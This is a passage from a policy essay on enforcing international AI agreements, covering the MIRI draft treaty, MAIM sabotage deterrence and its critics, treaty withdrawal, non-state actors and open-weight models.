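| Referral to the Security Council | The IAEA's referral of Iran in 2006 | The Council imposed sanctions that year | Fails, because it can veto any penalty |
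| Force | Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 | Iraq continued its programme in secret | Risks nuclear war |

The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, broke a treaty that limited missile defences. Consultation worked partly because the United States refused to conclude a new agreement on strategic weapons until the radar was gone. Both governments also had time to argue for six years, because the unfinished radar threatened nobody.

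AI disputes would need answers sooner than the ten days the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft treaty, gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is inadequate, the draft's Executive Council can order more monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions.

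The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could order a challenge inspection only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, requires a vote to stop an inspection. The draft partly makes up for this veto by letting the two countries run their own verification and see everything the treaty's technical staff learn.

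Treaty bodies can take privileges from a permanent member of the UN Security Council. In 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the executive council of the chemical weapons treaty, though it kept its membership and its vote. An AI treaty could give members something more valuable to lose, such as access to foreign data centres, but this would matter least to states with the most chips of their own.

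The Montreal Protocol put pressure on states that had not joined by restricting trade with them. From 1 January 1990, members had to ban imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members, according to *Article 4* as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). An earlier version on UNEP's site also barred developing-country members from exporting the chemicals to non-members from 1993, and planned a ban on imported products that contained them. A country that stayed outside would gradually have lost suppliers and customers. It is hard to tell how much these restrictions contributed to the protocol's universal membership, because members also paid poorer countries to switch and industry developed substitutes.

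The same treatment would suit chips, because customs officers can stop shipments of them, but not AI models. A foreign customer can use a model over the internet and sell the results as ordinary software or design work.

Broad sanctions have a mixed record. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium in 2015 in return for sanctions relief, while North Korea has kept building bombs under UN sanctions since 2006. Russia has continued its war in Ukraine despite some of the widest sanctions Western governments have ever imposed. Sanctions seem to work best when the target wants the trade more than the forbidden weapon and believes compliance will end them. The American withdrawal from the Iran deal weakened that belief.

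Export controls on chips are more closely connected to a violation, because they remove the means of repeating it. Scher and Thiergart note that they also concentrate compute in fewer countries, so a treaty needs fewer governments to take part. They are harder to use as a penalty, because a threat deters only if the target can avoid it by complying, and the United States already restricts sales to China without any treaty. It cannot threaten China with restrictions already in place, but it could offer to relax them in exchange for compliance and threaten to restore them. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors who could verify how foreign buyers use chips might make this exchange possible, and would let American companies sell more.

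A permanent member would have little to fear from the Security Council because it could veto action against itself. Russia has even used its veto to protect allies, as in 2017, when it ended the mandate of the UN investigators who were identifying the users of chemical weapons in Syria. Referral to the Council could still embarrass a permanent member, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects reputation to be the main reason great powers would comply with a limit on AI. Finke adds that a good reputation matters most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with others, which is uncertain.

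As a last resort, the MIRI draft allows "Protective Actions" against any state, member or not, if there is credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence or is about to. These actions include cyber-sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, governments must first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. An attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would end the attack, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a regime. Members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions.

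That promise would be hard to rely on, because a country that never joined has not made it, and a member whose data centre has been attacked may dispute that the conditions were met. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how far the right covers attacks that have not started, and a training run is much further from an attack than an army gathering at a border. The Charter also prevails over any other treaty, so members could not agree among themselves to permit force that it forbids.

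Some researchers want to build enforcement into AI chips. Finke describes proposals in which member states hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any one of them can halt a rival's AI development by withholding its key. This would work even against a permanent member of the UN Security Council, without a Council vote or military force. But a government could also withhold its key to coerce another state in an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. That reduces the abuse, but it also lets a violator's allies block enforcement, much as the Security Council veto does.

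### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a kind of enforcement that would not at first need a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it. Each would sabotage the other's project before it succeeded, and if both expected this, neither would try. They called the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

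A government would start with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a rival's training run. If the rival continued, the government would escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs design the next generation of AI without human researchers. To keep the arrangement stable, governments would discuss their triggers, allow some inspection, and avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that nobody could threaten them.

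Critics doubt that losing the project is enough of a penalty. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that stops voluntarily also loses its programme, so it may as well try. Suppose a project costs 4 and is worth 10 if it succeeds. The threat of sabotage deters the state only if sabotage would stop the project more than 60 per cent of the time. If success is worth 100, because it brings world domination, the threshold rises to 96 per cent.

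Sabotaging a rival's AI project probably would not work that often. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis points out that developers who discover sabotage can go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis had seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

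Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that sabotage can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. It could push the rival towards less dangerous methods and make it spend research money on protection. They also think critics underestimate how exposed AI projects are, since the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have poor security, and a few countries could cut off the supply of chips for months or years. Their reply is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but it gives less support to the claim that nobody would try to build superintelligence.

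Governments would also have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes two possible mistakes. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a better algorithm, much as the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many officials in January 2025. Abecassis also points out that the plan is circular, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections a government may not know when to carry out the threat.

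In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence does not need a precise trigger. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "devastating", and nobody has taken down the American power grid. They also cite projections that a recursion would need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. But the power grid is a poor comparison because everyone would notice if it went down. A company can automate its research a little more each month, so no single month's progress would seem to justify starting a war.

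The most serious objection is that sabotage could cause the war it is supposed to prevent. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that keep nuclear deterrence stable, such as an unmistakable trigger and a retaliation that is almost certain to succeed. They find that MAIM lacks four of these and may lack the other three. They also note that a 2018 American policy document left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might not dare to carry out its threat of sabotage.

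*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference mathematically. In a nuclear standoff, striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than

[I + (1 − π) × D] / π

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the cost of the attempt. With I at 1 and D at 100, a strike with a 10 per cent chance of success needs a prize of 910. At 90 per cent, a prize of about 12 is enough. Nuclear peace therefore depends on keeping π low, which is why countries hide missiles in submarines. The paper argues that a race to human-level AI has no such protection, because the winner would be too strong for the loser to punish. If the winner lost control of its AI, the loser would suffer too, so waiting would not be safe either.

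Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two cases differ, but say that critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. MAIM relies on disrupting a project beforehand instead of retaliating afterwards, so it can work even if the victim never learns who did it. They add that the race itself creates the danger of war, with or without their proposal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. But their answer on attribution does not remove the risk of escalation, because a country that guessed wrongly about who had sabotaged it could attack an innocent rival.

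The arrangement might also become more dangerous as security improved. If companies protected their projects well against hackers and spies, missiles would be the only threat left, and that situation would be dangerously unstable according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they protect their data centres by hiding, dispersing and defending them. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would justify a strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends making the American AI industry more resilient without trying to win the race or slow it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that if China's AI always remains nearly as good as America's,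 China is unlikely to be disempowered and so would have little reason to risk a war.

Hiding and dispersing data centres, as Mazarr advises, would make them safer from attack but much harder for treaty inspectors to count, so a later limit on training would be more difficult to verify. Hendrycks and Khoja instead want projects to be visible and vulnerable, and see sabotage as a first step towards agreements with proper verification.

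Sabotage is more credible as a backup to such an agreement than as a substitute for one. Abecassis recommends drawing the line much earlier, at chip production or at large concentrations of compute. An undeclared building with 10,000 chips is far easier to recognise as a violation than a gradual change in who writes a company's research code. Even then, threatening to attack the building would be reasonable if it belonged to a small state but reckless if it belonged to a nuclear power. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and decided against it.

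### Leaving a treaty

A state that wants to do something a treaty forbids may not need to cheat if it can leave. Finke examined eight agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none had specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. The agreements mainly set out how one dissatisfied member can withdraw.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The member has to explain the events but does not need anyone's approval. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended it a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, and announced in 2003 that only one day of the notice period remained. Many governments rejected this reasoning, and Finke notes that the UN still does not recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

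Governments would be less willing to join a treaty with no exit, and a member that changed its mind could cheat instead. An AI treaty especially needs an exit, since governments may quickly change their views of the risks and benefits. But a long notice period could be dangerous for the members that stay cautious. Finke imagines a country outside the treaty that acquires enough chips to match the leaders and starts to build a data centre. Developers have built one in about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice, which would let members leave in time to stay ahead. In a study of 86 international agreements, only 28 per cent had a notice period of four months or less.

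A four-month notice period would also let a member leave soon after deciding to race. During those months it could order chips and prepare its training data without breaking any limit on training. Negotiators could reduce this advantage by keeping inspectors at the departing member's data centres until the last day, and by agreeing that members would stop selling chips to any state that left. Under the MIRI draft, a state would gain even less freedom by leaving, because the rules on Protective Actions also apply to non-members.

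Finke prefers to plan the end of the agreement from the start. States would limit training for a fixed period while a new organisation worked out the conditions for developing AI safely. A state could withdraw earlier only in extraordinary circumstances. A fixed end date alone would be risky, because companies that expected the limit to expire would spend the last months preparing to train as fast as possible.

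Weapons treaties need a different safeguard because a member is most tempted to leave during a war. The landmine treaty requires six months' notice, and a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. Five of Russia's neighbours have left the treaty, all in peacetime, so the rule did not stop them. A treaty on autonomous weapons could copy this rule, but a government that expected a war would then have a reason to leave early.

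### A treaty without the major military powers

Løvold concludes from the November 2026 conference that states serious about regulating AI weapons will have to do so outside the CCW. They could negotiate a treaty by majority vote, probably without the United States, Russia or China.

The best argument for adopting a treaty that some states refuse to join is that it can still affect those states and their companies. The United States did not join the cluster munitions treaty, but in 2016 Textron, the last US manufacturer of the weapons, stopped making them. It blamed falling orders and a political climate that made foreign sales hard to approve. Several treaty members had also banned investment in such companies. A treaty on autonomous weapons could bar its members from supplying sensors, engines and software for prohibited drones, or from financing the firms that build them.

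Major powers may also join later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, but France and China did not join until 1992. France and Britain belong to both the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, so a treaty without the three largest military powers could still include two permanent members of the Security Council. Its members would also no longer have to weaken the text to satisfy Russia.

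Opponents reply that the treaty would bind only countries that pose no threat. Austria and New Zealand are unlikely to attack a city with drone swarms, and Ukraine could hardly give up a weapon that Russia was free to use. Members would have less control over suppliers than they had with cluster munitions, because Chinese companies dominate the market for small drones and their parts. The effect on outsiders can also wear off, as it did when the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. And Russia could cite a separate treaty as a reason to let the CCW talks lapse.

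The last objection is weak, since Russia has blocked those talks without that excuse. The others are good reasons not to expect the treaty to change how the major powers fight. Its supporters can still reasonably hope to make sales harder and to settle what the rules mean, so that states joining later would have a tested text. The treaty would need to let NATO members fight alongside the United States, as the cluster munitions treaty does. Those members would also have to decide whether they could accept targets from an American system that was illegal under their own rules.

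The case is much weaker for a ceiling on training, because nearly all the companies the treaty was meant to restrain would be outside it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country might catch up in a couple of years. Smaller powers have one source of leverage, the chip supply chain. The machines that make the most advanced chips come from the Netherlands, and many of the memory chips come from South Korea. Together, the Netherlands and South Korea could slow both superpowers, but they depend on American protection and would be very unlikely to try.

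### Companies and armed groups

Treaties on AI would bind governments, which would then have to control companies. Controlling a company is in some ways easier than controlling a state, because a company has no veto, police can search its offices, and a fine is more certain than an international sanction. But a government that wants its own companies to beat foreign competitors may investigate slowly or set fines too low, so other treaty members would need to check its enforcement as well as the companies' behaviour.

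Companies can also split forbidden work across countries. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. Their draft makes each of the three governments responsible for stopping its own part. It also forbids members to fund, host or teach prohibited research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work, so governments could plausibly keep track of many of them.

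Governments could influence these researchers with funding as well as punishment. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and other governments paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research, partly to keep them from selling their skills to other countries. The same approach would cost much more per person for AI researchers, who earn far more than Soviet physicists did, but it would still be cheap compared with a data centre.

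Armed groups have few of the usual reasons to comply with a treaty. A group whose members already face death or life in prison has little more to lose by breaking a rule on autonomous weapons. The Islamic State dropped grenades from modified commercial drones in Iraq in 2016 and 2017, and a similar group could now add freely available image-recognition software to such drones. Some groups care about their reputation, especially if they hope to govern. Dozens have signed pledges with Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation that negotiates with armed groups, to give up landmines.

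Governments have to make autonomous weapons harder for non-state armed groups to get. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from such groups. A similar rule could cover finished autonomous weapons, and the permanent members might support it because it would restrain their enemies but not them. It would do much less to stop groups from building their own weapons with parts such as cameras and small motors, which nobody can ban.

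A group that wanted to train a dangerous model would need more money, but not an impossible amount. The 16 H100 chips that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored cost about $500,000 in 2025. They are too few to train a leading model but enough to run or fine-tune a published one.

### Models that nobody can recall

Everyone can see when a company publishes a model's weights, so p, the probability of detection in the compliance model, is 100 per cent. Even a moderate penalty should therefore deter a company with assets to lose. But no penalty can reverse a release, because the company cannot recall the copies. An employee who leaks the weights anonymously, or a thief in another country, may not face a penalty.

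A treaty would have to control open-weight models before release. It could require developers to test a model with its safeguards removed, since users will remove them, and to wait for approval before publishing the weights. A developer could first offer the model on its own servers for several months, to discover dangerous uses while it could still shut them down. Every country with a capable developer would have to enforce the rule, because a model released in one country becomes available in all the others.

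Such a treaty would not cover models that are already public. According to Scher and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both exceed the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴, and anyone could download them before it was written. Governments could limit large-scale use of these models by restricting access to chips, but small-scale use would continue.

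Open release also helps enforcement. Arnold observes that Chinese companies' open models show American intelligence agencies what those companies can do. If a treaty stopped publication, rivals would have to learn the same things through inspections or spying. Negotiators could keep some of that openness by letting developers freely publish models that had passed the tests, and by giving foreign safety institutes access to the rest.
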